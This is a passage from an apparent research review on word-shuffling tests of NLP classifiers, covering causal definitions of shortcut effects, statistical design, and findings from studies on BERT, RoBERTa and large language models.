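The classifier's output is *f*(*k*, *m*), where *k* is the suspected shortcut and *m* is the rest of the text, including its word order. In this example, *f* is the probability of "negative", *k* is the name "Cage", and *k*\* is "Marlow", the name of an invented actor, which has no link to either label. The shuffling test keeps *k* the same and compares *f*(*k*, *m*) with *f*(*k*, *m*′), where *m*′ is the shuffled rest of the text.

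The name is the same in both terms, so their difference is the effect of changing *m* while *k* stays fixed. Suppose two classifiers each give the Cage review a probability of 0.80 in its normal order and 0.70 when shuffled. If the experimenter replaces "Cage" with "Marlow" in the normal review, the probability might fall to 0.30 for the first classifier and stay at 0.80 for the second. The shuffling test gives identical results for both, even though the first relies heavily on the name and the second ignores it.

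Causal inference defines the missing quantity precisely. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes the total effect of a cause from its direct effect, which excludes any effect through intermediate variables. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but also reduces them by preventing pregnancies, which make clots more likely. An actor can likewise affect a classifier's output directly, through his name, and indirectly, through the other words in reviews of his films, which differ from those in reviews of other people's films.

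Write *m*ₖ for the rest of a review as it would be with Cage in the film, and *m*ₖ\* for the rest as it would be with Marlow. The definitions, with E for the average over reviews, are then:

- The total effect changes the actor and lets the rest of the review change with him: E[*f*(*k*, *m*ₖ)] − E[*f*(*k*\*, *m*ₖ\*)].
- The controlled direct effect changes the name while the experimenter holds the rest of the text at a chosen *m*: *f*(*k*, *m*) − *f*(*k*\*, *m*).
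- The natural direct effect also changes only the name, but leaves each review with the surroundings it would have had with Marlow: E[*f*(*k*, *m*ₖ\*)] − E[*f*(*k*\*, *m*ₖ\*)].

Pearl illustrates the difference between the two direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. A patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, perhaps because the drug causes headaches. The natural direct effect for that patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is zero if the experimenter withholds aspirin, but not if they prescribe it. The same applies to a name that affects a classifier only when it appears among certain other words.

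Suppose reviews come in two kinds, with and without complaints about the plot, and the classifier gives these probabilities of "negative":

| Rest of the review | With "Cage" | With "Marlow" | Share of Cage reviews | Share of Marlow reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains | 0.90 | 0.80 | 60% | 40% |
| Does not complain | 0.40 | 0.10 | 40% | 60% |

The controlled direct effect of the name is 0.10 in reviews that contain complaints and 0.30 in other reviews. The natural direct effect is the average of the two, weighted by the share of each kind among Marlow reviews, which gives 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. The average output is 0.70 for Cage reviews and 0.38 for Marlow reviews, so the total effect is 0.32. The total effect is larger than the natural direct effect because reviewers of Cage's films complain more often, and complaints also affect the classifier's output.

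For a shortcut test, the direct effects are the relevant ones. A classifier that responds to complaints about a plot is doing its job, even if Cage's films attract more of them. (Some methods for correcting a biased classifier also use this framework, subtracting what it would predict from the keywords alone.)

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* explains that the basic obstacle in causal inference is that nobody can observe the same case both with and without the treatment. Classifiers are easier to study than patients in this respect, because an experimenter can run a trained classifier on both versions of a review and subtract one output from the other. Another assumption the survey lists, consistency, still causes trouble. It fails if a treatment comes in several unrecorded versions with different effects. Replacing a name is this kind of treatment, because a famous replacement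 might have associations of its own. It is reasonable to average over several replacement names and report how much the results differ between them.

### Four texts instead of two

An experimenter can test the effects of both the shortcut and word order by making four versions of each review, with the name either present or replaced and the words either in order or shuffled. Both shuffled versions should use the same random order, as in "drags the not Cage never plot here dull is and" and "drags the not Marlow never plot here dull is and". Otherwise, a difference between the classifier's outputs for the two could come from the order of the words rather than the name.

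Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities of "negative":

| | In order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| "Cage" | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "Marlow" | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Shortcut effect | 0.25 | 0.10 |

All four probabilities are above 0.5, so the classifier predicts "negative" every time and the same-prediction rate is 100% with either name. But the shortcut effect (the controlled direct effect of the name) is 0.25 in ordered text and 0.10 in shuffled text. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.15.

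Clinical researchers use this two-by-two layout to test two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction as *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀, where *p*₁₁ is the response rate with both treatments, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ are the rates with only one, and *p*₀₀ is the rate with neither. Treating the name "Cage" and normal word order as the two treatments gives 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.55 + 0.60 = 0.15. This is also the difference between the effects of word order for the two names, since normal order raises the probability by 0.10 when the name is "Cage" and lowers it by 0.05 when the name is "Marlow".

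The bottom row shows that the label stays "negative" after shuffling even without the name, presumably because of "dull" and "drags". An experimenter who saw only the top row might wrongly attribute the label to the name. The name still matters, because a shift of 0.25 would flip the label of a somewhat more favourable review. But estimating that shift from the shuffled column would give less than half its true size. This violates premise 4, which requires the name to have the same influence in scrambled text as in normal text. Comparing labels could not have revealed the violation here.

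### Probability or log-odds?

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the units. Suppose the name raises the probability of "negative" from 0.80 to 0.90 in ordered text and from 0.50 to 0.692 in shuffled text. In probability, its effect is 0.10 in ordered text and 0.192 in shuffled text, so it seems to have more influence when the words are shuffled. In log-odds, its effect is 0.81 in both, so there is no interaction.

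*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of two scales, differences or ratios of probabilities. No interaction in differences means *p*₁₁ = *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀, and no interaction in ratios means *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ = *p*₁₀*p*₀₁. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀)(*p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀) = 0, which is true only if at least one factor has no effect by itself. Reporting an interaction without naming the scale therefore gives readers very little information.

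Epidemiologists disagree about which scale to use. *Distributional interaction* finds the argument for differences persuasive when the aim is to detect causes that reinforce each other, and warns that odds ratios can make interactions hard to interpret. For a classifier, though, there is a good argument for log-odds, because a typical two-label classifier computes the log-odds from the text and then converts them into a probability with an S-shaped curve. If the name always adds the same amount to the log-odds, the classifier is treating it the same way everywhere. The name's effect on the probability will still vary, because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

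Probabilities change little near 0 and 1, which is a practical problem for tests like these. The RoBERTa model that Gupta and colleagues trained on film reviews had an average confidence of 99.75% on ordinary reviews, which leaves little room for a name to raise the probability. Log-odds have the opposite weakness. They magnify changes that make no practical difference, such as a rise in probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds. It makes sense to report both, since log-odds show whether the classifier treats the name the same way in original and shuffled text, and probabilities show how much this matters for its output.

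In the two-by-two example, the interaction is present on both scales, because the name's effect in log-odds is also larger in ordered text (1.19) than in shuffled text (0.44). This does not show how the interaction arises inside the classifier. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* makes a similar point about disease, distinguishing statistical interaction, which depends on the statistical model, from two causes that depend on each other in the body.

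### Which texts should the average cover?

A shortcut effect may be 0.25 in one review and larger or smaller in another, so the average depends on the choice of reviews. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) makes this choice part of its definition of an effect. The paper studies how features of a text affect its readers, such as whether internet slang makes a product review seem more helpful, but its definition also works for classifiers.

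They divide a text into the focal feature, whose effect they want to know, and the non-focal language, which is everything else. The isolated causal effect is the average change in the response when the focal feature changes and the non-focal language follows the same distribution, *P*\*, in both conditions. In the notation used above, it is

τ\* = E[*f*(*k*, *m*) − *f*(*k*\*, *m*)], with *m* drawn from *P*\*.

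Lin and colleagues contrast this with the natural causal effect, where the non-focal language differs between the conditions as it does in real texts. The name is confusing because this quantity resembles Pearl's total effect, not his natural direct effect. In the complaints example, the natural causal effect is 0.32.

The isolated effect in that example depends on *P*\*. It is 0.18 if *P*\* reflects the reviews that mention Cage, and 0.22, the natural direct effect, if *P*\* reflects the reviews that mention Marlow. If the corpus has equally many of each, using the whole corpus gives 0.20. For a suspected shortcut, the reviews that mention Cage are the sensible choice because the shortcut can affect only those reviews.

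Lin and colleagues mostly work with existing texts and responses, so they can't change one feature and observe the same reader again. Instead, they compare different texts and adjust for the non-focal language, which they represent by a limited set of numbers, such as counts of word categories or a language model's internal codes. Any such representation omits something. If an omitted feature tends to accompany the focal feature and also affects the response, the estimate will include the omitted feature's effect. An analyst who compared Cage reviews with Marlow reviews and didn't adjust for complaints would estimate the name's effect at 0.32, when the isolated effect across the corpus is 0.20.

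This error is called omitted variable bias, and Lin and colleagues show that its square is at most σ²ν²*C*ᵧ²*C*ᴅ². Here σ² is the mean squared error in predicting the response from the focal feature and the representation. The factor ν² becomes large when some kinds of text occur almost exclusively with or almost exclusively without the focal feature, leaving few comparable texts in the other group. The analyst sets *C*ᵧ and *C*ᴅ to reflect how much the omitted features could matter. A more detailed representation usually reduces σ² but can increase ν², because a text described more precisely is harder to match.

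They tested this on Amazon reviews with artificial "helpful" votes generated from ten word categories, so they knew the true effects. As they increased the number of other categories in the representation from two to nine, their estimates moved closer to the truth. A second test, on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, was less decisive because all the 95% confidence intervals included both the result of a clinical trial and zero.

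When testing a classifier, an experimenter can avoid most of this difficulty by changing only the name. The rest of the text is then identical in both versions, so nothing needs to represent it. The difficulty returns if a language model rewrites the whole sentence, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure.

The remaining issue is the choice of *P*\*. Swapping names in shuffled reviews also measures an isolated effect, but *P*\* then consists of scrambled text. In the two-by-two example this effect is 0.10, which is correct, but few users of the classifier would want to know it. The move from ordinary to scrambled text is a distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model was trained on and those it is tested on, and the effect in scrambled text need not match the effect in ordinary text.

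### How many texts, and how many shuffles?

If an experimenter shuffles 200 reviews 100 times each, the 20,000 resulting predictions are not independent pieces of evidence. Nearly all versions of a review full of words like "dreadful" will be classified as negative, so the hundredth version adds little evidence beyond the first ten.

Pham and colleagues' results show how strong this dependence can be. On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, their models kept an average of 75.7% of their correct labels after a single shuffle. If shuffles of the same text were independent, only about 25% of texts would keep their label through five shuffles (0.757⁵). In a separate check on RoBERTa, 62.5% did. On QNLI, which pairs questions with passages that may answer them, the expected share under independence is about 57%, and the actual share was 79.6%. The comparison is rough because the averages cover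 three models and the check covers one, but that difference can't explain gaps this large.

Ignoring the dependence makes results look far more precise than they are. Suppose the same-prediction rate is 80%, and half of the variance in whether a label survives lies between texts and half between shuffles of the same text. The standard error of the rate (its typical sampling error) is then

√[(0.08 + 0.08/*R*)/*N*]

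for *N* texts with *R* shuffles each, where 0.08 is half of the total variance, 0.8 × 0.2.

| Texts | Shuffles per text | Predictions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.7 points |

Treating the 20,000 predictions in the third row as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 points, about a seventh of the correct value. Going from 10 shuffles to 100 barely reduces the standard error, while using ten times as many texts cuts it by two thirds for the same amount of computing. Many shuffles are still useful for studying a particular text.

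The remedy is to average the results within each text, so that each text contributes one number, and to treat the texts as the sample. The bootstrap is a simple way to get a confidence interval. The experimenter draws 200 texts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the overall rate from the drawn texts' averages. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. For the two-by-two design, the number for each text is its interaction, averaged over shuffles. If the data include several reviews of the same film, it is safer to resample whole films, because those reviews probably resemble one another.

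*What BERT is not* (2019), which tested BERT's ability to predict missing words, reports the mean and standard deviation over 100 shuffling runs. That standard deviation measures how much the result varies with the word order for a fixed set of texts, but not how much it would change with other texts. A set of 200 reviews could give nearly the same rate in all 100 runs and still be unrepresentative.

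Resampling reviews or shuffles does not measure variation between classifiers. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that rely on the actor's name to different degrees, and an experimenter who tests only one of them will not see this difference. A claim about a training method, as opposed to a single trained model, needs several training runs, and the experimenter should report how much the shortcut effect varies between them.

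## What have experiments with shuffled text found?

Text classifiers usually give most texts the same label after the words are shuffled, but the share depends heavily on the task and the data set. Few experiments have shown which words determine those labels. The early studies, from 2020 and 2021, mostly tested small classifiers such as BERT. The newest study tests large language models and investigates why so many of their answers stay the same.

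### Large language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, alongside small, older-style classifiers. They gave the language models sentence pairs from MNLI and ANLI without training the models for the task. ANLI is a harder collection of the same kind, whose writers tried to compose second sentences that would fool strong models.

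They altered the pairs in 19 ways. Some alterations shuffled single words or blocks of words, others removed a whole class of words such as nouns, and one deleted the first sentence. For each alteration they calculated how much of the model's above-chance performance remained:

*R* = 100 × (*s* − *c*)/(*s*₀ − *c*)

Here *s*₀ is the accuracy on normal text, *s* is the accuracy on altered text, and *c* is the chance level, which is one third for three labels. *R* is 100 if accuracy stays the same and 0 if it falls to chance.

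Plain accuracy was misleading because altered text pushed many models towards a single answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52% on normal text. Its *R* was only 22 by plain accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each answer's average score across all pairs before picking the highest-scoring answer. This cancels a constant preference without using the correct labels, and it raised the model's *R* to 49. The preference for one answer accounted for 27 of the 78 points that the model seemed to have lost, so plain accuracy alone can make such a preference look like lost information.

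The corrected *R* values after shuffling were:

| Model | MNLI, single words | MNLI, blocks of three | ANLI, single words | ANLI, blocks of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 69 | 15 | 34 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 52 | 72 | 2 | 20 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52 | 70 | 2 | 19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32 | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 64 | 26 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42 | 55 | 21 | 33 |

On MNLI, these models kept between a third and a half of their above-chance performance when words were shuffled individually. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy, for example, fell from 89% to about 62%. All six models lost more from shuffling than from removing every noun, so they clearly depend on word order. Sinha and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model in 2021 that kept roughly 59% by the same formula. The comparison is loose because their test left out short sentences and used a stricter shuffling rule, but it gives no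 reason to think that large language models depend less on word order than their predecessors did.

Retention differs more between the two data sets than between most models. Both OLMo models kept half of their performance on MNLI and almost none on ANLI, although one has more than four times as many parameters as the other. A retention figure therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular data set.

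Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, may be an exception. With the nouns removed, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, while the other models kept much more on MNLI. This result is based on plain accuracy on 400 pairs per task.

### Shortcuts or memory?

A language model could give the same answer to a scrambled MNLI pair as to the original because the pair was in its training data and the words alone are enough to identify it. The unchanged answer would then reflect memory and would not show whether the model uses shortcuts. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items in training data.

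Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorization in several ways, including a search of public training data for the OLMo family. They found the first sentences of 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of those in MNLI. The models had probably seen more of the ANLI text, yet they held up worse on it when it was altered. Within each data set, they held up no better on altered pairs whose first sentence was in the training data than on the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in seven of 80 such comparisons, where about four would be expected by chance, and those seven differences went in both directions.

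One test for shortcuts used a simple classifier trained on only the second sentence of each pair. It labelled 54.3% of MNLI pairs correctly. The pairs it got right ("easy" pairs) must contain some cue in the second sentence, and negation is the best-known example. If a language model relies on such cues, shuffling should reduce its accuracy less on easy pairs, because the cue words are still there.

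The three models that held up best on MNLI lost less on easy pairs than on hard ones after shuffling. The difference was 10.2 points for OLMo 3 32B and 6.7 points for OLMo 3 7B. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never" along with the other function words (small grammatical words), easy pairs lost more than hard ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no reliable advantage on easy pairs after shuffling, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

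The most direct evidence came from 368 new sentence pairs that no model could have seen, so memory can't explain the results. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took most of the first sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that weren't being tested wrote the second sentences, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and only those with undisputed labels were kept. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the pairs written to avoid cues (37 to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the pairs written to avoid cues.

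But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report results on these new pairs only for word removal, so the shuffling evidence for shortcuts comes from the easy and hard MNLI pairs. The two styles also differ in more than their cues. For example, the second sentences without cues are longer.

The study makes a good case that cues in the second sentence help answers survive, but it doesn't establish which cue words matter. It doesn't measure the effect of "never" or any other single word, and leaving only nouns and verbs removes a lot besides negation. Putting the adverbs back, which presumably restores "not" and "never", raised *R* on MNLI by 19 to 24 points in the four models whose weights are public. Putting the adjectives back instead raised it by 16 to 19 points, although adjectives are not the suspected cues.

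A model can also answer correctly after shuffling because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five models yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical collection, and deleted the passages that contained the evidence. The models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance, on a measure that isn't affected by a general preference for "yes". A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the wording of the questions probably didn't reveal the answers. The models had most likely learned the biomedical facts elsewhere.

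### The first same-prediction rates

Taware and colleagues proposed shuffling as a simple test of keyword reliance in 2021. Their procedure, ShufText, takes the test texts that a classifier labels correctly and counts how many keep the same label after their words are shuffled. They applied it to film reviews and to TREC-6, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for, such as a place or a number.

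One study compared four classifiers: a CNN, an LSTM, ULMFiT and BERT. The CNN detects short sequences of words, and the LSTM reads words one after another. Both learned only from the task's training texts. ULMFiT, which is built from LSTM layers, and BERT had first learned from large amounts of general text.

| Classifier | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: same prediction | Questions: accuracy | Questions: same prediction |
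|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 79.5% | 93.3% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| LSTM | 80.3% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| ULMFiT | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.0% | 71.2% |
| BERT | 92.5% | 83.0% | 95.0% | 66.5% |

The two more accurate classifiers kept fewer of their original labels after shuffling, which suggests that they learned to use more of the word order during general pretraining. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNLI. InferSent, an older network, was right on 84.2% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had first labelled correctly, compared with 70.7% for RoBERTa.

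Taware and colleagues concluded that all four classifiers rely heavily on keywords, partly because the classifiers usually remained confident on scrambled text. This conclusion is too strong for BERT on the questions, because BERT changed its label on a third of those it had classified correctly (about 160 of 475), even though every word was still present. The conclusion is more plausible for the CNN and the LSTM, but the experiment doesn't show which keywords they might rely on, because a classifier that relied on "dreadful" would have scored the same as one that relied on an actor's name.

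### Could the classifiers tell that the text was scrambled?

Taware and colleagues retrained all four classifiers with scrambled text as an additional class to see whether they could recognize it. BERT recognized 98.0% of scrambled reviews and 94.6% of scrambled questions, while its accuracy on normal text stayed about the same. The LSTM recognized only 33.1% of the scrambled reviews and 28.4% of the scrambled questions.

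Given the BERT result, the original classifier may have had information about word order and still assigned the same label to scrambled reviews, because it was never trained to treat them differently. Its 83.0% in the first experiment therefore does not show that BERT was unable to detect word order.

In another variation, the additional class consisted of ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. Taware and colleagues concluded that this had no effect on how the classifiers handled shuffled text, but their figures for the questions don't support that. BERT's same-prediction rate rose from 66.5% to 86.6% and the LSTM's fell from 94.2% to 72.6%, while accuracy on normal questions changed by less than two percentage points for both. The changes in same-prediction rate are much too large to come from the sampling of test questions. They could have come from the new class or from chance differences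 between training runs, but either way, a single same-prediction rate is a poor guide to how a type of classifier will behave.

Gupta and colleagues looked for ways to make RoBERTa reject damaged text, which included much more than shuffled text. They first tried three standard methods for making a classifier's confidence match its accuracy, but these barely helped. On MNLI, the best of them reduced the average agreement between answers to original and reordered text only from 82.4% to 80.4%.

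They then compared three remedies:

- Rejecting any text on which the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold.
- Training the classifier to be uncertain about damaged texts and then applying such a threshold.
- Adding the label "invalid" and training the classifier to use it on damaged texts.

| Remedy | MNLI: accuracy | MNLI: damaged texts detected | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: damaged texts detected |
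|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | – | 94.0% | – |
| Threshold only | 83.4% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Training for uncertainty, then threshold | 86.1% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Label "invalid" | 85.4% | 97.1% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

A confidence threshold alone works badly because the classifier is almost as confident on damaged text as on normal text. Training on damaged examples works much better, but it lowers accuracy by one or two points on these two tasks.

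Learning to detect shuffled text helps a classifier detect only similar kinds of damage. One classifier trained this way also detected 99.9% of texts with their words in reverse order, but only 32.9% of texts from which Gupta and colleagues had deleted the less important half of the words. It had evidently learned to detect disordered words, but not to recognize more generally when a text makes no sense.

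### Which tasks need word order?

Pham and colleagues made the most systematic comparison across tasks. They trained BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on six tasks. Each task has two labels, so chance is 50%. The table gives the share of correct predictions that stayed correct after shuffling, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Single words shuffled | Blocks of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
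|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| Does the passage entail this sentence? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| Are these two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| Is this review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| Does the passage answer this question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

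Performance fell to chance only on the grammar task. On the others, most of the models' labels stayed the same even when every word in the shuffled sentence could move. On a seventh task, which asks for a similarity score between 0 and 5, the rank correlation between the models' scores and human scores fell only from 0.897 to 0.878.

The noun-swap results suggest a keyword shortcut most strongly for duplicate questions, where the models kept 86.9% of their correct labels even though a swap usually produces a different question. The models kept 97.8% for film reviews, but this is weak evidence because swapping nouns often leaves the opinion unchanged.

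Pham and colleagues also tested ANLI and found a word-order sensitivity score of 0.63, higher than on any task in the table except CoLA. Years later, large language models showed the same contrast between ANLI and easier data sets, which again suggests that the data sets are an important part of the explanation.

### What did the surviving labels rest on?

Pham and colleagues used LIME to find out which words mattered in the film reviews. LIME hides words at random and estimates how much each one contributes to the predicted label. They applied it to reviews that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in five random orders. In 57% of these reviews, the word with the largest contribution appeared in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The review was always positive when that word was positive, and was negative 94.4% of the time when it was negative.

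From this they infer that a single word can predict at least 60% of the labels in the set. The selection almost guarantees the near-perfect match, because LIME picks the word that pushes hardest towards the predicted label, and in these reviews the predicted label was always correct. The 60% figure also appears to depend on the words missing from the dictionary being just as predictive as those in it.

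It is still reasonable to conclude that RoBERTa relies on words such as "thrilling" in these reviews. But those words are legitimate evidence of an opinion, so the study gives no reason to call them shortcuts.

For the questions paired with passages, Pham and colleagues found a mechanism in RoBERTa's attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between words of the input. Of the model's 144 heads, 15 specialized in linking similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever the words stood. Switching off these 15 heads lowered accuracy on pairs that the model had labelled correctly from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

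This is stronger evidence than a same-prediction rate, because the experimenters intervened on the suspected cause. It also explains why shuffling had so little effect, since reordering the question's words doesn't change which of them also occur in the passage. Relying on this overlap would be a shortcut, though not a keyword shortcut, if it led the model to accept passages that share words with the question but don't answer it. The model did make such mistakes when a noun swap had changed the question's meaning.

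Gupta and colleagues studied the same problem by damaging texts in nine ways. Simple reorderings had similar effects. On MNLI, RoBERTa kept its original label for 79.4% of examples after the words were shuffled, 79.1% after they were sorted alphabetically and 76.9% after they were reversed.

In another test, researchers estimated how much each word contributed to RoBERTa's answer and replaced the less important half with random words. The classifier kept 63.0% of its labels on MNLI and 78.1% on film reviews. Because half the original words were gone, this is better evidence than shuffling that a few words can be enough to determine a review's label. However, the method doesn't distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones. In a review that mentions both "dull" and "Cage", it could keep either word or both.

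Gupta and colleagues also reversed the usual experiment, training RoBERTa only on shuffled reviews and testing it on normal ones. It scored 92.0%, compared with 94.0% after normal training. Sinha and colleagues got a similar result on MNLI, with 87.7% after training on shuffled pairs and 90.6% after normal training.

Gupta and colleagues take this result as support for the view that the models learn spurious correlations. It more directly shows that the words in these data sets, in any order, are enough to learn the task almost as well. Those words include legitimate evidence such as "dreadful", and a classifier that learned only from such words would give the same result.

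### One accepted order or most of them?

Sinha and colleagues found that RoBERTa labelled at least one of 100 shuffled versions correctly for 98.7% of MNLI pairs. This figure is nearly useless as a measure of insensitivity to word order, because guessing randomly among the three labels would do better over 100 versions. Even with ten versions, guessing would be right at least once for 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ = 98.3% of pairs.

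Sinha and colleagues reply that chance can't explain their result, because RoBERTa was usually confident in its correct answers on shuffled text, and a model that was guessing would spread its probability evenly across the labels. RoBERTa's confidence shows that it was not undecided, but chance could still explain the result, since a model that confidently gave different labels to different word orders would score just as well.

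The problem is worse on ANLI. RoBERTa labelled 45.6% of the unshuffled pairs in the first round correctly, and 89.7% of pairs had at least one shuffled version that it got right. The second figure is about double the first, but only someone who already knows the correct label can pick out the successful order, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. For pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly before shuffling, it was right on an average of only 39.2% of shuffled versions, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

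The corresponding average on MNLI, 70.7%, is more informative. RoBERTa averaged a similar 72.6% on a comparable Chinese data set, so the pattern is not limited to English.

Leftover phrases only partly explain why shuffled text can still receive the correct label. Versions that kept more of the original neighbouring word pairs were more likely to be labelled correctly, but so were 66% of those that kept the fewest. RoBERTa was also right more often when shuffling happened to place words next to the types of word that usually surround them, such as a noun after an adjective. The older networks did not show this pattern. RoBERTa thus seems to respond to some features of word order even in a scrambled sentence.

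Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs. One was right on 58.1% and the other on 37.8%. RoBERTa got all of them right because the experimenters had chosen only shuffled versions that it labelled correctly, so the paper's comparison of RoBERTa with the experts is unfair. The better expert scored 64.9% on the half of the pairs whose original version RoBERTa had also got right. That is not far from RoBERTa's general average of 70.7%, so some people can evidently work out a good deal from scrambled text. None of these results identifies a particular shortcut, and Sinha and colleagues did not set out to find one.

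### When order matters more

Training can change how much a classifier uses word order. Before RoBERTa's normal training, Pham and colleagues trained it to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped. Afterwards it was more sensitive to shuffling. The share of its correct labels that stayed the same when the words were shuffled fell from 80.8% to 64.0% on RTE and from 84.3% to 77.0% on film reviews.

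Its accuracy on normal text hardly changed, rising on average from 72.2% to 73.2% on RTE and falling from 94.5% to 94.2% on the reviews. Two classifiers can therefore be equally accurate on a benchmark and still differ greatly in how much they depend on word order. Shuffling can reveal this difference, so it is useful even when it can't identify a shortcut.

More recent studies have moved to tasks in which the form of a sentence should matter. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, asked seven large language models to detect metaphors in about 2,900 sentences, each built around one metaphorical word. An example is "The council appealed by case stated", where that word is "appealed". They made three kinds of change:

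- They shuffled all the words.
- They moved only the metaphorical word, to the beginning, the middle or the end.
- They replaced it with a word of similar meaning but a different grammatical type, such as the noun "complainant".

Ye and colleagues conclude that metaphor detection is sensitive to such irregularities. Moving one word while keeping the others in order is a useful addition to a full shuffle because it tests whether the position of a suspected keyword matters. However, the model's answers are hard to interpret in this task. Odd word use is a common sign of metaphor, so a model might call a scrambled sentence metaphorical just because it is strange.

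Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, studied a single grammatical pattern, found in phrases such as "day to day" and "room to room". They trained a probe rather than examining BERT's predictions on an ordinary task. The probe is a simple classifier that takes BERT's internal numbers for the word "to" and classifies the phrase as a real case of the pattern or a lookalike such as "sticking plastic to plastic".

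No noun appeared in both the training and test phrases, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing nouns. The probe was more than 90% accurate by BERT's fifth layer. A comparison classifier that used the nouns but not their context was about 68% accurate.

They then shuffled only the words inside the phrase, turning "room to room" into "to room room" or "room room to". Probes on the first three layers often still accepted the shuffled phrase, but those on later layers mostly rejected it, with the best results at layer nine. BERT's internal numbers therefore contain information about the order of these words as well as their identity.

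A film review classifier built on BERT would not necessarily use that information. Rejecting the altered phrases may also have been easier than it appears, because they were all wrong and Scivetti and Schneider had trained the probe only on phrases in normal order. A probe that rejected anything unfamiliar would have scored just as well.

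## Does shuffling destroy the meaning?

Premise 2 of the shuffling argument is that shuffling a text's words destroys its meaning. This is true of only some texts, because word choice often conveys the same information as word order. If a reader can still work out a scrambled review's opinion, a classifier might do so too, and an unchanged label would then not be evidence of a shortcut.

### What can survive

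Three things can survive a shuffle:

- The lexical content always survives, and the topic usually survives with it. A scrambled match report still contains "goal", "striker" and "referee".
- Some compositional meaning survives because a reader can guess it. Given "chef", "onion" and "chopped", almost anyone will conclude that the chef chopped the onion.
- A few phrases survive by chance, as when "not" happens to land in front of "dull" again.

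"Man bites dog" is different because its words also make "dog bites man", which is a more likely event, so a reader who guesses from the words will probably guess wrong. Shuffling provably destroys the difference between two texts like these. They contain the same words, so if every order is equally likely, each scrambled version is as likely to come from one text as from the other. No person or program can then do better than chance at telling which text was the original.

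The proof also applies to texts with opposite labels, such as "the film is good and not bad" and "the film is bad and not good". On equal numbers of both, any classifier will average 50% accuracy after shuffling. The guarantee weakens slightly if the experimenter rejects shuffles that reproduce the original order. "Man bites dog" then has five possible shuffles, one of which is "dog bites man". Someone who knew the rule and had to choose between these two sentences as the original would know that a shuffle reading "dog bites man" came from "man bites dog", and vice versa. They could identify the original 60% of the time.

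The Cage review is more like the chef sentence. Its ten words can also be rearranged as "the plot is not dull here and Cage never drags", and most sensible sentences made from them are favourable, because the two negations can cancel the two complaints. A reader of the scrambled version could reasonably guess that the review was positive. The classifier in the example labelled both versions negative, so a correct guess at the meaning can't explain its answer. If it had labelled both versions positive, such a guess would be a serious alternative explanation to the shortcut.

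### Guessing who did what to whom

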